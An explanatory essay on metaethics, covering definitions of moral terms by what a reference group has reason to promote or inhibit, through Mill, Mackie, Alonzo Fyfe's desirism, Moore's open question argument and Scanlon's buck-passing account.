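# Defining moral terms by what we have reason to promote or inhibit, and the problem of who "we" are

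## What does it mean to define a moral word by reasons?

"Lying is wrong" has the grammar of a plain description, like "lying is common", but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, it describes. This dispute belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what could make moral claims true. According to one family of answers, to call lying wrong is to claim that the people who have to live with liars have reason to discourage lying, for instance by distrusting liars, scolding children who lie and prosecuting witnesses who do.

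The views in this family share a general definition: a thing is good if and only if a certain group has reason to promote it, and bad if and only if that group has reason to inhibit it. An act is wrong if and only if the group has reason to inhibit it. The definition is appealing partly because it seems to let people answer moral questions by ordinary inquiry. Nobody needs a special moral sense to find out that false invoices cost customers money, or that customers want to keep their money.

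Philosophers offer such definitions with different aims. Some try to report what people already mean by a moral word. Others propose what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* calls a reforming definition, an account of what people would do better to mean, which keeps what was useful in the old word and drops its confusions. A survey of ordinary speakers could refute a report of usage without refuting a reforming definition, though a critic can still object that the reform loses something the old word was for.

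### Three blanks

As it stands, the general definition settles no case at all, because "a certain group", "reason" and "promote or inhibit" are placeholders.

The reference group consists of the people (or other agents) whose reasons count. A card-sharp's partners have reason to encourage his lies, but the other players at the table have reason to stop them, so changing the reference group from the partners to the players reverses the verdict on the same lie.

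The definition also depends on which response people have reason to make. People have reason to inhibit malaria, but nobody thinks that malaria acts wrongly, and blame doesn't affect mosquitoes. An account of moral wrongness, rather than badness in general, therefore has to name a narrower response, such as blame or punishment. Alonzo Fyfe's desirism, for example, confines morality to desires that praise and condemnation can strengthen or weaken. An account must still choose among these narrower responses, since people can have reason to avoid a bore without having reason to punish him.

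That leaves the word "reason", which is harder, because philosophers use it for two different things.

### Motivating and normative reasons

A motivating reason is a state, such as a desire, that moves or could move an agent to act. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude, whether or not it moves the agent. Suppose a man tells his insurer that thieves took a watch he never owned. His desire for the money is a motivating reason. Unknown to him, the insurer checks every such claim and prosecutes the false ones. That fact is a normative reason for him not to make the claim, although it cannot move him while he does not know it.

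Most contemporary philosophers who study reasons for acting start from some version of the distinction between reasons that justify an action and reasons that explain it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Justification, Motivation, Explanation* (2016). A person's beliefs and desires can explain an action that nothing justifies. In an older entry in the same encyclopedia, *Reasons for Action: Justification vs. Explanation*, a character named Galahad does something wholly pointless because he falsely believes it will serve his indefensible ends.

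If "reason" means a motivating reason, "people have reason to discourage lying" means that people have desires that do or could move them to discourage it. That is easy to check, but it counts a lynch mob's desires equally with anyone else's. If "reason" means a normative reason, the sentence means that something really does count in favour of discouraging lying. The mob is then less of a problem, but the definition explains one evaluative word by another, and we still need to know what a normative reason is. The philosopher Stephen Finlay answers in *Explaining Reasons* that a normative reason for an action is an explanation of why acting that way would be good in some respect. Anyone who accepts his answer cannot then explain "good" by normative reasons without circularity.

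A popular response is to tie normative reasons to desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action: Internal vs. External* (2008) introduces the idea with Max and Caroline, who are deciding whether to eat at the Alcove, a restaurant where the onion rings are the size of doughnuts but parking is difficult. Each fact affects their motivation a little, which is some sign that it is a reason. Reasons internalists hold that reasons for action always bear some such relation to the agent's motivation, and reasons externalists deny this.

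Bernard Williams, whose paper *Internal and external reasons* gave the dispute its name, observed that "A has a reason to" do something seems open to two interpretations. On one, the sentence is false unless the act would serve some motive of A's, and on the other, A's motives do not matter. Williams favoured the first. Harrison and Craig (1998), in *Internal and external reasons*, summarise him as holding that the demands of justice give me no reason to act unless I happen to want to be just, and that even my own distant future gives me a reason only if I am psychologically disposed to care about it.

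The simpler claim that all reasons derive from desires is often called the Humean theory, after David Hume. Michael Huemer rejects it in *Moral Motivation*, where he argues that reason can produce moral judgements that motivate and justify actions independently of desire. In the insurance case, other customers will pay for the false claim through their premiums. If the man does not care about them at all, an externalist can still count their loss as a reason against the fraud, but an internalist has to base any such reason on something else the man cares about, or would care about on reflection.

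Under the general definition, an internalist can still call a remorseless person's acts wrong, because the reasons that count are the reference group's and may not include the offender's. Finlay (2008) makes a closely related point about the murderer Charles Manson in *The error in the error theory*. People can agree that Manson's crimes were profoundly wrong without supposing that their wrongness had any rational authority for him, just as they can agree that an apple is bad without supposing that its badness has authority for the apple. One consequence is that Manson may have had no reason to stop, apart from what other people were going to do to him. Many philosophers reject this consequence and hold that morality gives everyone reasons, regardless of what they want.

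### Mill: wrong acts and deserved punishment

The idea is older than this vocabulary and appears in the discussion of justice in the fifth chapter of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill noticed that in several languages the word for "just" grew out of words for law or command. People later came to judge existing laws by the laws that ought to exist, and they also called private conduct unjust even where nobody wants a magistrate to interfere. In the private cases, he thought, people still feel that the offender should be punished, and they openly disapprove to make up for the missing penalty.

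Mill then saw that this holds for every kind of wrong, so it cannot distinguish injustice. He decided that an act is unjust when it violates a particular person's right. For Mill, calling any act wrong implies that the agent ought to be punished for it, if not by law, then "by the opinion of his fellow creatures", and failing that by his own conscience. Perjury can be punished by law, a lie to a friend by other people's disapproval, and a lie that nobody discovers by the liar's conscience. A duty is something that others may exact from a person as they would a debt. People also want and admire many acts that they don't think anyone is bound to do, and they encourage these by persuasion rather than compulsion.

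Mill's response is punishment, in a very broad sense. He adds that prudence or other people's interests may count against actually enforcing a duty, so "ought to be punished" cannot mean "punishing would be best on the whole". It is closer to "would have no right to complain".

Mill bases these reasons on general utility, the happiness of everyone concerned. He is most explicit about this when he defines a right as something that society ought to defend a person in possessing. A man who happens to earn £300 a year has a right to compete fairly for that sum but no right to the sum itself. The owner of £10,000 in three per cent stock does have a right to his £300 a year, because society has undertaken to provide it. Mill says that general utility is the only reason he can give for society to defend anyone's rights. He distinguishes this reason from the urge to hit back, which drives people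 to punish. He believes that humans share this urge with other animals and that it has nothing moral in it until people subordinate it to the common good. In the terms used above, the urge is a motivating reason and utility supplies the normative one.

Mill is less consistent about whose reasons count. He usually writes "society", but when he describes how far sympathy can extend, he mentions a person's attachment to "his tribe, his country, or mankind", three groups that could differ over what to punish. He settles on mankind in his recapitulation, where he says that the rule of conduct behind justice must be common to all and intended for their good. His definition also involves another group, because it begins with what "we" call wrong. *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism* takes this "we" to be Mill's audience. Those readers could be the authorities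 on how they use the word "wrong" and still be poor judges of what mankind has reason to punish.

### Mackie: good things and the requirements they satisfy

J. L. Mackie analyzed "good" instead of "wrong", and wanted a single account of its moral and everyday uses. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he proposed that a good thing is "such as to satisfy requirements (etc.) of the kind in question". Lossau (2022) points out in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms* that this formula is meant to cover a good kitchen knife as well as a good deed. By requirements Mackie meant "something like interests or wants" (quoted in Finlay). Paul Ziff had earlier held a similar view, reported by Scanlon (2023), that "good" means answering to certain interests, with the context supplying which ones.

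Mackie's account of reasons fits the formula. Roughly, there is a reason to do something when doing it would tend to satisfy a requirement that the context picks out. Ridge (2020) explains in *Reinventing Ethics* that the requirement can come from desires, from interests or from an institution such as chess or promising. Mackie holds that when a reason is the agent's own, and not merely a rule of some institution, it is constituted by the agent's desires together with the facts about what would cause what.

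Mackie's definition of "good" doesn't mention any response to good things. A knife that suits the cook is a good knife whether or not anyone praises it. Getting from this to the general definition requires adding that having a requirement gives people reason to promote whatever satisfies it, which Mackie's account of reasons more or less provides. In the moral case, his view already includes a response, because he regards morality as an institution, and institutions in his sense include socially enforced sanctions against people who deviate.

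Mackie deliberately leaves it to the context to settle whose requirements count. Ridge lists some possibilities for a claim about what is morally good: the institutions of the speaker's society, another society or a merely possible one; the speaker's personal standards; or the rules implicit in a sacred text. A spy's lie can be good by the requirements of the intelligence service and bad by those of the spy's hometown, and Mackie's definition alone gives no grounds for preferring either verdict.

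Mackie did not think that most people talk about morality this way. He believed that they usually mean to invoke requirements built into the fabric of the universe, and that no such requirements exist. Scholars disagree about how much moral talk he thought could survive this discovery. Ridge reads him as advising people to drop the claims to objectivity and keep the error-free senses that moral words already have. Selim Berker, in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist*, reads him as accepting moral values so long as they depend on human desires and choices. Lossau thinks Mackie stayed neutral, and cites a passage in which Mackie says that the assumption of objectivity is part of the conventional meaning of moral terms. If Mackie is right about that, a definition by requirements or reasons can only be a proposal to change what moral terms mean.

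### Subjectivism, relativism and the word "we"

Two views are easy to confuse with the general definition. Subjectivism is the view that the truth of a moral claim depends on an individual's attitudes. In the simplest version, as Suikkanen describes it in *Subjectivism, Relativism and Contextualism*, a woman who says that eating meat is wrong is reporting that she disapproves of it. Moral relativism is the view that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's, and that no standard is uniquely correct. In its simplest version, the same woman is reporting that most people in her community disapprove of eating meat.

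The general definition does not by itself amount to subjectivism or relativism, because having reason to discourage a practice is different from disapproving of it. A community that admires duelling may have excellent reason to eliminate it. But this difference disappears on some accounts of whose reasons count and what those reasons depend on. If the reference group is the speaker alone, and her present attitudes supply the reasons, the result is subjectivism. If the group is whichever society the speaker belongs to, and no society's reasons take precedence over another's, the result is relativism. A definition that counts everybody's reasons, and does not let them vary with what people happen to want, is neither subjectivist nor relativist.

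The reference group therefore matters a great deal, and people usually specify it as "we", as in "we have reason to condemn lying". The word often goes unquestioned because speaker and listener assume the same group. Finlay gives the example of a rugby captain in a mid-game huddle who tells his players which play they ought to run. He doesn't need to add "if you want us to score a try", because his players share that aim, though the other team wants the play to fail. Finlay argues that moral standards mostly go unstated for the same reason. In other settings it is seldom so clear who "we" are, and one speaker can belong to many groups. Suikkanen counts himself among Europeans, Finns, Britons, the people of Birmingham and academics. These groups may have reason to condemn different things, and the word "we" doesn't specify which one is meant.

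## How does Alonzo Fyfe's theory derive moral claims from desires?

Alonzo Fyfe has developed his theory mostly on a blog, which had nearly 2,000 essays by 2012. He called it desire utilitarianism in early posts such as *Promoting Desire Utilitarianism* (2007) and later renamed it desirism. In *Beyond the Surf and Spray* (2019), Joel Marks uses "desirism" for a different, amoralist view, which recommends giving up moral belief and acting on one's considered desires.

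In Fyfe's theory, desirism, the reference group is "people generally" and the relevant reasons are motivating reasons. The general definition covers promoting or inhibiting anything, including an act. In desirism, people use praise, condemnation, reward and punishment to promote or inhibit desires in one another, and acts get their moral status from desires. Lying is wrong, on this view, because people generally have reason to give one another an aversion to lying.

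### From one man's desire to a moral claim

Fyfe sets out the derivation step by step in *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts* (2012). In his example, Albert wants to be married to Kate. In Fyfe's notation, Albert has a desire that P, where P is the proposition "Kate is married to Albert". Fyfe treats this desire as a fact about Albert's brain, no more mysterious than the fact that Jim has a blood pressure of 134/88. Albert either has the desire or doesn't, though it may be hard to find out which.

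Suppose P is true in some state of affairs, S. Because Albert desires that P, he has a motivating reason to bring about S. Fyfe thinks desires, by their nature, provide such reasons.

Albert also has a motivating reason to give someone else the desire that Q if doing so would help bring about S. If Kate's father opposes the marriage but would relent if he cared more about her happiness, Albert has a reason to make him care more. Fyfe regards this as ordinary reasoning from ends to means. Anyone who wants a car that costs $25,000 has a reason to get $25,000, even if he can't get it or wants other things more. Albert likewise has a reason to weaken any desire in other people that would hinder S.

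These reasons would be useless if nobody could change anyone's desires, so Fyfe adds that some desires are malleable. He says that praise and reward strengthen desires, and condemnation and punishment create aversions, by acting on the brain's reward system. He distinguishes this from bribery and deterrence. A threat gives a man a reason to obey without changing his other desires, whereas praise and blame can change what he wants for its own sake. In *Obligation, Prohibition, and Permission* (2018), Fyfe compares two communities. In one, people lie whenever they expect to profit, and only fear of the consequences stops them. In the other, people dislike lying the way some people dislike broccoli, so they usually tell the truth even when they could get away with a lie. Most readers would rather live in the second, and Fyfe thinks people help choose between the two every day when they reward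 honesty or let a lie pass.

So far the argument concerns only what one agent has reason to do. To reach morality, Fyfe argues that people generally have "many and strong" reasons to promote some desires, such as the desire to help others in need, and some aversions, such as those to killing, lying, breaking promises and taking other people's property. They therefore also have reason to praise and condemn accordingly, just as someone with reason to change a tyre has reason to get the jack out of the boot. Using moral words is one way to praise and condemn. Anyone who calls a man a liar is both describing him as someone people have reason to condemn and condemning him.

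The steps about Albert are fairly secure if "reason" means motivating reason. The generalisation is an empirical claim, and much harder to check. Fyfe accepts that it could turn out false. Followers of Ayn Rand think that people have most reason to promote selfishness, and he says that this has to be settled by evidence. But he supports the generalisation with everyday examples rather than measurements. When a reader, Matthew Fuller, asked how anyone could calculate desires that people hardly know they have, Fyfe answered that a rough answer is enough, as when someone estimates the total in a few dozen bank accounts by adding up the largest. That is a fair reply about killing, where nearly all the reasons are on one side, but it is less helpful where the reasons are closely balanced. "Many" and "strong" can also conflict, since a practice might give a thousand people a weak reason to promote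 it and ten people a strong reason to stop it. Fyfe explains "strong" as motivational force, the power of a desire to override its owner's other desires, but this gives no obvious way to compare the force of different people's desires.

The derivation also relies on the premise that desires are the only reasons for action that exist. Fyfe thinks that divine commands and intrinsic values provide no reasons at all, not just weaker ones. In *Promoting Desire Utilitarianism*, he discusses a campaigner who says that the extinction of the spotted owl would be intrinsically bad. Fyfe thinks this claim is false, but the campaigner still has a desire that the owls survive. The campaigner can try to spread that desire, or point out that the owls eat pests which would otherwise multiply and thwart desires that his listeners already have.

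Fyfe supports the premise mainly by appealing to how people explain intentional action. On his account, desires set a person's ends, beliefs identify the means, and the explanation needs no other kind of reason. He admits that habit also explains some behaviour. If someone switched the Z and X keys on his keyboard, he might type "Alonxo" out of habit even though he knew about the switch. He adds that the habit gives him no reason to type an X. This seems right, but it means that some causes of action are not reasons, and philosophers who believe in normative reasons will add that some reasons are not causes.

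### Good desires and right acts

Fyfe calls a desire good if it tends to fulfil other desires, regardless of whose they are. He infers that people generally have many and strong reasons to promote it universally. A bad desire tends to thwart other desires, so people generally have reason to inhibit it. In *Action Guidingness* (2017), he then defines three categories of act. An act is obligatory if and only if a person with good desires and no bad ones would characteristically do it in the circumstances, and prohibited, or wrong, if and only if she would characteristically not do it. It is permissible but not obligatory if she might or might not do it, depending on her other interests.

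*What does it mean to say that a person has an obligation* (2016) gives the example of a man who has borrowed $50 from a co-worker and promised to pay her back the next day. He is obliged to bring the money to work because a person with good desires would. He does not need to have those desires himself, so he still meets the obligation if he pays only because he is afraid of a scene in the office.

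Fyfe compares his definitions with the virtue ethics of Rosalind Hursthouse, who defines a right action as what a virtuous agent would characteristically do in the circumstances. The two accounts have nearly the same form, but for Fyfe, a good person's traits are those that people generally have reason to promote.

A good person can have conflicting desires. She has an aversion to lying, but she cares more about innocent people's lives, so she would lie to soldiers looking for Jews she was hiding. Fyfe thinks lying is obligatory in those circumstances. He can ask how strong a good person's aversion to lying is compared with her other desires, so he doesn't need a list of exceptions to a rule against lying.

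The permissible category covers most of daily life. Fyfe likes the dark meat of a chicken and his wife likes the white, so they never quarrel over dinner, and people have reason to encourage this kind of variety. They also have reason to encourage variety in careers, because a town in which everybody wants to teach and nobody wants to build is worse for nearly everyone than a town with mixed tastes. Fyfe counts this category as an advantage over forms of utilitarianism that require people always to maximize utility, since that requirement leaves them almost no room to choose a career because they like it.

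Fyfe explains on the Desirism Wiki that he evaluates desires, rather than acts directly, because people can't turn their desires on and off. A desire that does good in a rare emergency is still there on ordinary days, so people have to judge it by its effects in the everyday circumstances its owner is likely to meet. They may therefore have reason to condemn an act that happened to turn out well if the desire behind it usually does harm.

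Some desires are harder to change than others, which complicates the definition of a good desire. A desire might fulfil many others and yet be impossible to teach, in which case nobody would have reason to promote it through praise. Fyfe comes close to this point in a reply to a reader of the 2007 post. He says that an easier way of changing a desire could affect which desires count as good or bad, because the difficulty of changing a desire is itself a reason not to try. "Tends to fulfil other desires" and "people have reason to promote it" are therefore not quite equivalent, and the second fits the rest of his theory better.

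Fyfe agrees with Finlay's point about Manson, that an act can be wrong even if the wrongdoer has no reason to avoid it. In his 2018 posts, he distinguishes "I have a reason", which requires a desire of my own, from "there is a reason for me", which requires only that somebody has a desire my act would serve. He applies this to an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, in which a man becomes convinced that he is obliged to give 10 per cent of his income to famine relief but says he doesn't care. On Fyfe's account, the man has accepted that people generally have reason to condemn people like him. That would bother most people, because they want to avoid condemnation or at least don't want to deserve it. But Fyfe concedes that the connection between accepting an obligation and caring about it is contingent, and would fail for someone who feared no punishment and didn't care what others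 thought of him.

### Alph and Betty

Fyfe's smallest model of the theory, in *Desirism* (2012), has two inhabitants. Alph lives on a small planet, and his only desire is to gather stones. He doesn't want the stones to be in a pile, and a finished pile is a nuisance to him because he can't gather stones again until they are scattered. Betty has no desires. Alph has two injections he could give her, one that would make her want to gather stones and one that would make her want to scatter them.

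His best option is to make her a scatterer. Then he can go on gathering and she can go on scattering for as long as they keep up with each other.

Fyfe agrees that nothing he has written gives Betty a reason to care about Alph's desires for their own sake. But if Alph lost interest in gathering, Betty would soon have nothing left to scatter, so she has a reason to protect his desire. Alph has the same kind of reason to protect hers, even though neither shares the other's desire or feels anything for the other. Fyfe sums this up by saying he argues for desires *that* satisfy other people's desires, not for a desire *to* satisfy them.

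The injection does the job of praise and condemnation in ordinary life, but far more reliably. The reasons in the example also depend on the circumstances. If a steady wind began to blow the stones into heaps, Betty would no longer need Alph and would have no reason to preserve his desire. The example also helps to explain why Fyfe's definition of a good desire includes the word "universally". Betty has reason to preserve Alph's desire to gather stones, but if she shared it, the stones would soon be in one large pile, with none left for either of them to gather. Similarly, people have reason to want some others to enjoy teaching or engineering, but no reason to want everyone to prefer it.

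### A hundred people and their promises

Promise-keeping is different, because people have reason to want it from everybody. Suppose that in a community of 100, each member desires that others keep their promises with a strength of 5, and desires not to be held to her own with a strength of 2. If she can spread an aversion to promise-breaking only by acquiring it herself, she has a net reason of 3 to promote it. The same is true of the other 99, so people generally have reason to promote the aversion, and breaking a promise is therefore wrong in ordinary circumstances.

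Nobody in this community has to care about anybody else. One member may want her wages on Friday and another may want company at the cinema, but they agree about promises because reliable promises help people get almost anything they might want.

Fyfe can admit that a member would do better still if everyone except her had the aversion, since she would then gain 5 and lose nothing. Suppose that her gain of 5 comes equally from the 99 other members, about 0.05 from each. If she alone breaks promises, she avoids a loss of 2, but the others lose 5 in total. They therefore have reason to wish that she had the aversion, whatever she has reason to do.

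It is less clear that any one of them has reason to act. Each loses only about 0.05 through her, so if a neighbour would lose 1 in time and unpleasantness by rebuking her, reforming her is not worth his while. It becomes worth his while only if the rebuke keeps at least 20 of the people he deals with to their promises. Fyfe does think condemnation works this way, and says in *Types of Excuses* (2012) that it should serve as a lesson to others in society as well as to the person at fault. Even so, all 100 members could have reason to want the aversion to spread while each had reason to leave the rebuking to someone else.

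The members also need not be so similar. If one of them made so many promises that the burden of keeping them was 6, she would have a net reason of 1 against the aversion. The other 99 would still have their reasons for it, and her promise-breaking would still be wrong, because Fyfe's claim is about people generally and does not require unanimity.

Adding up the original 100 net reasons gives 300, but Fyfe doesn't want people to make such totals as large as possible. He calls that reading the most common misinterpretation of his work, and the theory's old name, desire utilitarianism, probably encouraged it. He denies that desire fulfilment has any special value. A parent who wants her child to be healthy is trying to bring about the child's health, and may never think about fulfilling desires. Fyfe tests this with a choice between two outcomes. In one, the child is well but the parent will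 believe that he is suffering horribly. In the other, the child is suffering horribly but the parent will believe that he is well. A concerned parent chooses the first, because she wants the child to be well.

When critics ask why they should care about fulfilling other people's desires, Fyfe replies that perhaps they shouldn't. He says he is describing how prescriptions work. He regards "How do we get people to adopt desire utilitarianism?" as a confused question, but "Should we promote an aversion to deception?" as a sensible one, which people answer by looking at the desires they already have. This is a good reply to the charge that he has covertly assumed a supreme goal. His theory still somewhat resembles utilitarianism, because anyone judging whether a desire is good has to consider its effects on everybody's desires, even if nobody has to make those effects her aim.

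### Excuses and negligence

Fyfe uses excuses to test his theory. He defines an excuse as a claim that blocks the inference from an apparently bad result to the conclusion that the agent deserves condemnation, and he lists six kinds: accident, false belief, denial of harm, consent, the greater good and deserved punishment.

Fyfe gives the example of a driver who goes through a stop sign, injures a pedestrian, and says that his brakes failed. If they did, even someone who cared a great deal about pedestrians could not have stopped in time, so the next question is why they failed. If somebody tampered with them, that person is to blame. If the driver hadn't had them inspected in ten years, people can still condemn him, because a person with enough concern for others would have had them checked. If he was driving home from an inspection at which the mechanic made a mistake, the excuse holds,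 unless he chose that mechanic for being unreliable but cheap. At every stage, the investigator is looking for somebody whose desires differ from those that people generally have reason to promote, and if there is no such person, condemnation serves no useful purpose.

Fyfe treats false beliefs separately from bad desires, because a person with excellent desires can still do harm through ignorance. He describes a runner who drinks what looks like a glass of water but is a liquid that causes cramps. Someone who tells her that she shouldn't have drunk it is correcting her beliefs, and Fyfe calls this a practical "ought". If she takes money from a wallet someone left on a table, better information might not have changed what she did. Telling her that she shouldn't have taken it criticizes her desires, so this "ought" is moral.

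Blame also requires that the person could have acted differently. Fyfe is a determinist and thinks that beliefs, desires and habits cause what people do. According to the Desirism Wiki, "could have done otherwise" means that the agent would have done otherwise if she had wanted to, and that she could have wanted to, which is true if the relevant desires were malleable. Fyfe also asks his opponents why people should respond to a bad act of free will with condemnation rather than by spinning anticlockwise. His own answer is that condemnation helps change the desires that cause bad acts.

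Fyfe corrected his theory to account for negligence. He had once defined a wrong act as one that a person with bad desires would do. But a truck driver who keeps going when she is too tired has no bad desire, since she only wants to reach her destination. She lacks enough concern for the other people on the road. Fyfe therefore redefined a wrong act as one that a person with good desires and no bad ones would not do, so that a missing desire can make an act wrong. How careful a driver has to be depends on how much concern people have reason to promote. It should be enough to get an exhausted driver off the road, but people have little reason to promote so much anxiety that nobody dares to drive.

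Fyfe also treats excuses as evidence of what "wrong" means. Wrongdoers typically say that nobody was really hurt, that the victim deserved it or that it was for the greater good. Each of these claims, if true, would count against the view that people have reason to condemn them. Fyfe asks why people would argue about wrongness in these terms if "wrong" didn't mean something like "what people have reason to condemn". The pattern fits his theory, but it would also fit Mill's, which ties wrongness to deserved punishment, and probably any theory on which blame should follow a fault in the agent. It therefore gives little reason to prefer desirism to its rivals.

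### Objective facts without intrinsic values

Fyfe holds that there are no objective moral values but that there are objective moral facts. By an objective value he means an intrinsic one, a goodness or badness located in the thing itself. He asks readers to imagine murders emitting "badons" and acts of charity emitting "goodons" as radiation, and he agrees with Mackie that no such intrinsic values exist.

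A statement can be objectively true without describing an intrinsic property. It is a fact that the Earth orbits the Sun at an average distance of about 150 million kilometres, but that distance is a relation between the two, not a property of either alone. Fyfe thinks that moral facts are also relations, chiefly between malleable desires and other desires. Believing that people have reason to promote kindness does not make it true, and a whole population could be wrong about it. He says that the followers of a president who habitually lies have many and strong reasons to condemn him, whether or not they realise or admit it.

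In Fyfe's theory, moral facts can change and still be objective, just as the Earth's distance from the Sun would still be objective if a passing planet dragged the Earth into an orbit of 200 million kilometres. If the members of the invented community came to gain only 1 from other people's promises while still losing 2 by keeping their own, each would have a net reason of 1 against promoting the aversion to breaking promises, and breaking promises would no longer be wrong there. Moral facts therefore depend on what people want, but not on what anyone believes about those facts. This distinguishes desirism from subjectivism, because no individual's attitudes settle whether a moral claim is true.

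Eli Horowitz, a reader who thought "moral" should mean more than this, commented on the 2012 post that it was a joke to call Fyfe's facts moral. Fyfe replied that Horowitz was free not to call them that. He said that whether desirism is a moral theory depends on how one defines "moral", just as whether Pluto is a planet depends on how one defines "planet".

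## Is having reason to promote something the same as its being good?

If Fyfe were only announcing how he intends to use the word "moral", his comparison with Pluto would settle the argument. But people who define "good" by reasons usually think they have discovered what other people mean by the word, or what goodness is. Either belief could be false even if everyone agreed whose reasons to consider.

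### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore devised the best-known test for such definitions in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He applied it to a definition he considered one of the more plausible, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. If we desire to desire A, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition gave the meaning of "good", this question would mean "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore was confident that nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. He granted that everything we desire to desire might be good, but since we can understand doubting this, he concluded that being good and being something we desire to desire are two different notions.

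The same test applies to the general definition. Suppose nearly everyone in some country loves bullfights and wants more of them. If "reason" means a motivating reason, these people have reason to promote a love of bullfighting. A visitor can accept this and still ask whether a love of bullfighting is good, without seeming to misunderstand the word "good".

If "reason" means a normative reason, the question is harder to keep open. Someone who agrees that there is more to be said for promoting a thing than against it, and then asks whether it is good, may seem to be asking a question they have already answered. Definitions in moral terms can still fail the open-question test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Bertrand Russell persuaded Moore that Moore's early definition of "ought" as what will produce the most good failed it. But in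 an unfinished preface to a second edition, Moore allowed that defining "good" as what one ought to desire would leave the essence of his view intact. He mainly opposed philosophers who defined "good" in wholly non-moral terms, such as "pleasant" or "highly evolved".

Moore's defenders have answers to most of the standard objections. William Frankena complained in 1939 that Moore's argument begs the question, because anyone who believes that "good" means "pleasant" will deny that "pleasure is good" means more than "pleasure is pleasure". Moore could answer that it certainly seems to mean more. But if a correct definition always had to look trivial, nobody could learn anything by defining a concept, so people must sometimes fail to see what their own concepts contain. Moore's defenders accept this, but add that people who adopt a correct definition usually come to see it as merely spelling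 out what the word means, and that no amount of thinking about pleasure makes the definition of "good" as "pleasant" seem that way.

Since the 1970s, the most influential reply has been that words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. "Water" and "H2O" don't mean the same, and it took experiments to discover that water is H2O. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, even if reflection on the word "good" would never reveal this. *Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood 2013) defines reductionism as the view that moral facts are identical to facts of another kind. A philosopher who gives this reply can be a reductionist in that sense, since the view is about facts and a difference in meaning between words doesn't refute it.

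Derek Parfit objected that "good" doesn't work like "water". To be water is to be whatever stuff explains the behaviour of what we find in lakes and rivers, which leaves chemists to discover what that stuff is. He thought that the idea of goodness leaves nothing to be filled in this way. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another problem. If "good" did work like "water", then people in another world, where a different property played the relevant role, would use "good" to refer to something different. If they denied that kindness is good and we affirmed it, the two claims wouldn't contradict each other, yet it seems plain that we would be disagreeing.

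Philosophers have reached no consensus on any of this. *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015) reports that the most influential attempts to save the core of Moore's argument concern the role of ethical concepts in deliberation. For example, a father in the bullfighting country can know exactly what his neighbours want and still not have decided whether to teach his daughter to love the fights.

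### Asking what a speaker means

In a February 2018 discussion of Parfit's objections to naturalism, Fyfe wrote that desirism does not say what moral words mean. On his account, to call something good is to say there are reasons to bring it about or preserve it. As far as the word's meaning goes, those reasons could be divine commands, intrinsic values or the verdicts of an impartial observer. But Fyfe believes desires are the only ultimate reasons that exist, so a value claim is true only when some suitable relation to desires makes it true.

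This is a better position than the one he took in the comments on *Desirism and Objective Moral Facts*, where he told Eli Horowitz that to call something good is to say that some agent has a motivating reason to realise it. The visitor's question about bullfighting is awkward for that account of what "good" means, but not for the 2018 version, on which she is sensibly asking whether there are any reasons besides what people want. The 2018 version also has the gap that Parfit said was missing, since "good" now refers to whatever there is reason to bring about, and it takes further argument to show that only desires can supply the reasons. The drawback is that the whole theory depends on this further argument. Anyone who thinks that the bull's pain counts against bullfighting, whatever anybody wants, will reject the premise about desires, and Fyfe can't defend it by appealing to the meaning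 of "good".

Luke Muehlhauser, who had worked with Fyfe, proposed in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011) that we ask each speaker which reduction they intend. He compares moral disputes with the old puzzle about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. It does if "sound" means vibrations in the air but not if it means an experience in somebody's brain, and once the meaning is settled there is nothing left to argue about. If the neuroscientist Sam Harris says that "better" means "tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures", we can find out whether a welfare state is better than a religious dictatorship. If the theologian William Lane Craig says that "ought" means "approved of by a just and loving God", Muehlhauser replies that no such being exists. He thinks Moore's question is out of place in these conversations, because the speaker has already said what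 he is using "good" to mean.

That works for speakers who know what they mean. But Muehlhauser also imagines Alex, who wants to do what is right but isn't sure what she means by "right", and he admits that asking her for a definition won't help. He hopes that a better understanding of the mind will eventually answer her. He suspects that the definitions people offer never quite match what they had in mind, because their values are too complicated for them to see. He thinks this is why Moore's question feels open for any simple definition. If he is right, "what people have reason to promote" is probably also too simple to be what Alex means.

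Fyfe partly adopted the proposal in *Luke Meuhlhauser's Moral Pluralism* (2011). He wrote that instead of calling something "wrong", he often says that people generally have many and strong reasons to condemn it, then gives the reasons. He thought he could not give up moral words in public debate, since listeners might conclude that everything is permitted. A commenter objected that Muehlhauser's approach makes real disputes look verbal. Arguing over whether we ought to promote racial equality is not like arguing over whether a watermelon is a fruit or a vegetable. Replacing "ought" with "have many and strong reasons to" would not help, because a racist can say that we have many and strong reasons to oppose equality, and we could then call that dispute verbal too.

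The second half of this objection is weaker than the first. Fyfe says what he means by a reason, so once the two people adopt his usage, they are asking which desires people have and what would fulfil them, and evidence could settle that. But they may have been arguing about a different question. If a perfect survey of desires supported the racist, the defender of equality would probably conclude that many people had bad desires rather than change her mind about equality.

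### Passing the buck

Many philosophers who define value by reasons mean normative reasons. They belong to a tradition that explains value by the attitudes a thing merits. On this view, to be admirable is to be fitting to admire. The tradition goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick and Franz Brentano in the nineteenth century. T. M. Scanlon revived it in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) with his buck-passing account, which holds that for a thing to be good is for it to have other properties that give reasons to favour it.

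Scanlon (2023), in *Understanding Good of a Kind and Good for in Terms of Reasons*, illustrates the idea with a hammer. A carpenter has reason to choose a hammer because it is well balanced and has a smooth handle that won't give her blisters. If she counted its being a good hammer as one more reason, she would be counting the balance and the handle twice. There are exceptions. Someone buying a present for a friend who does carpentry has no nails to drive himself, and his reason for buying the hammer is that it is a good one.

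Scanlon's account covers more responses than the general definition does. We have reason to promote some good things, and to admire, emulate, preserve or take pleasure in others. He suggests that philosophers have concentrated on promotion partly because Moore and other moral theorists did.

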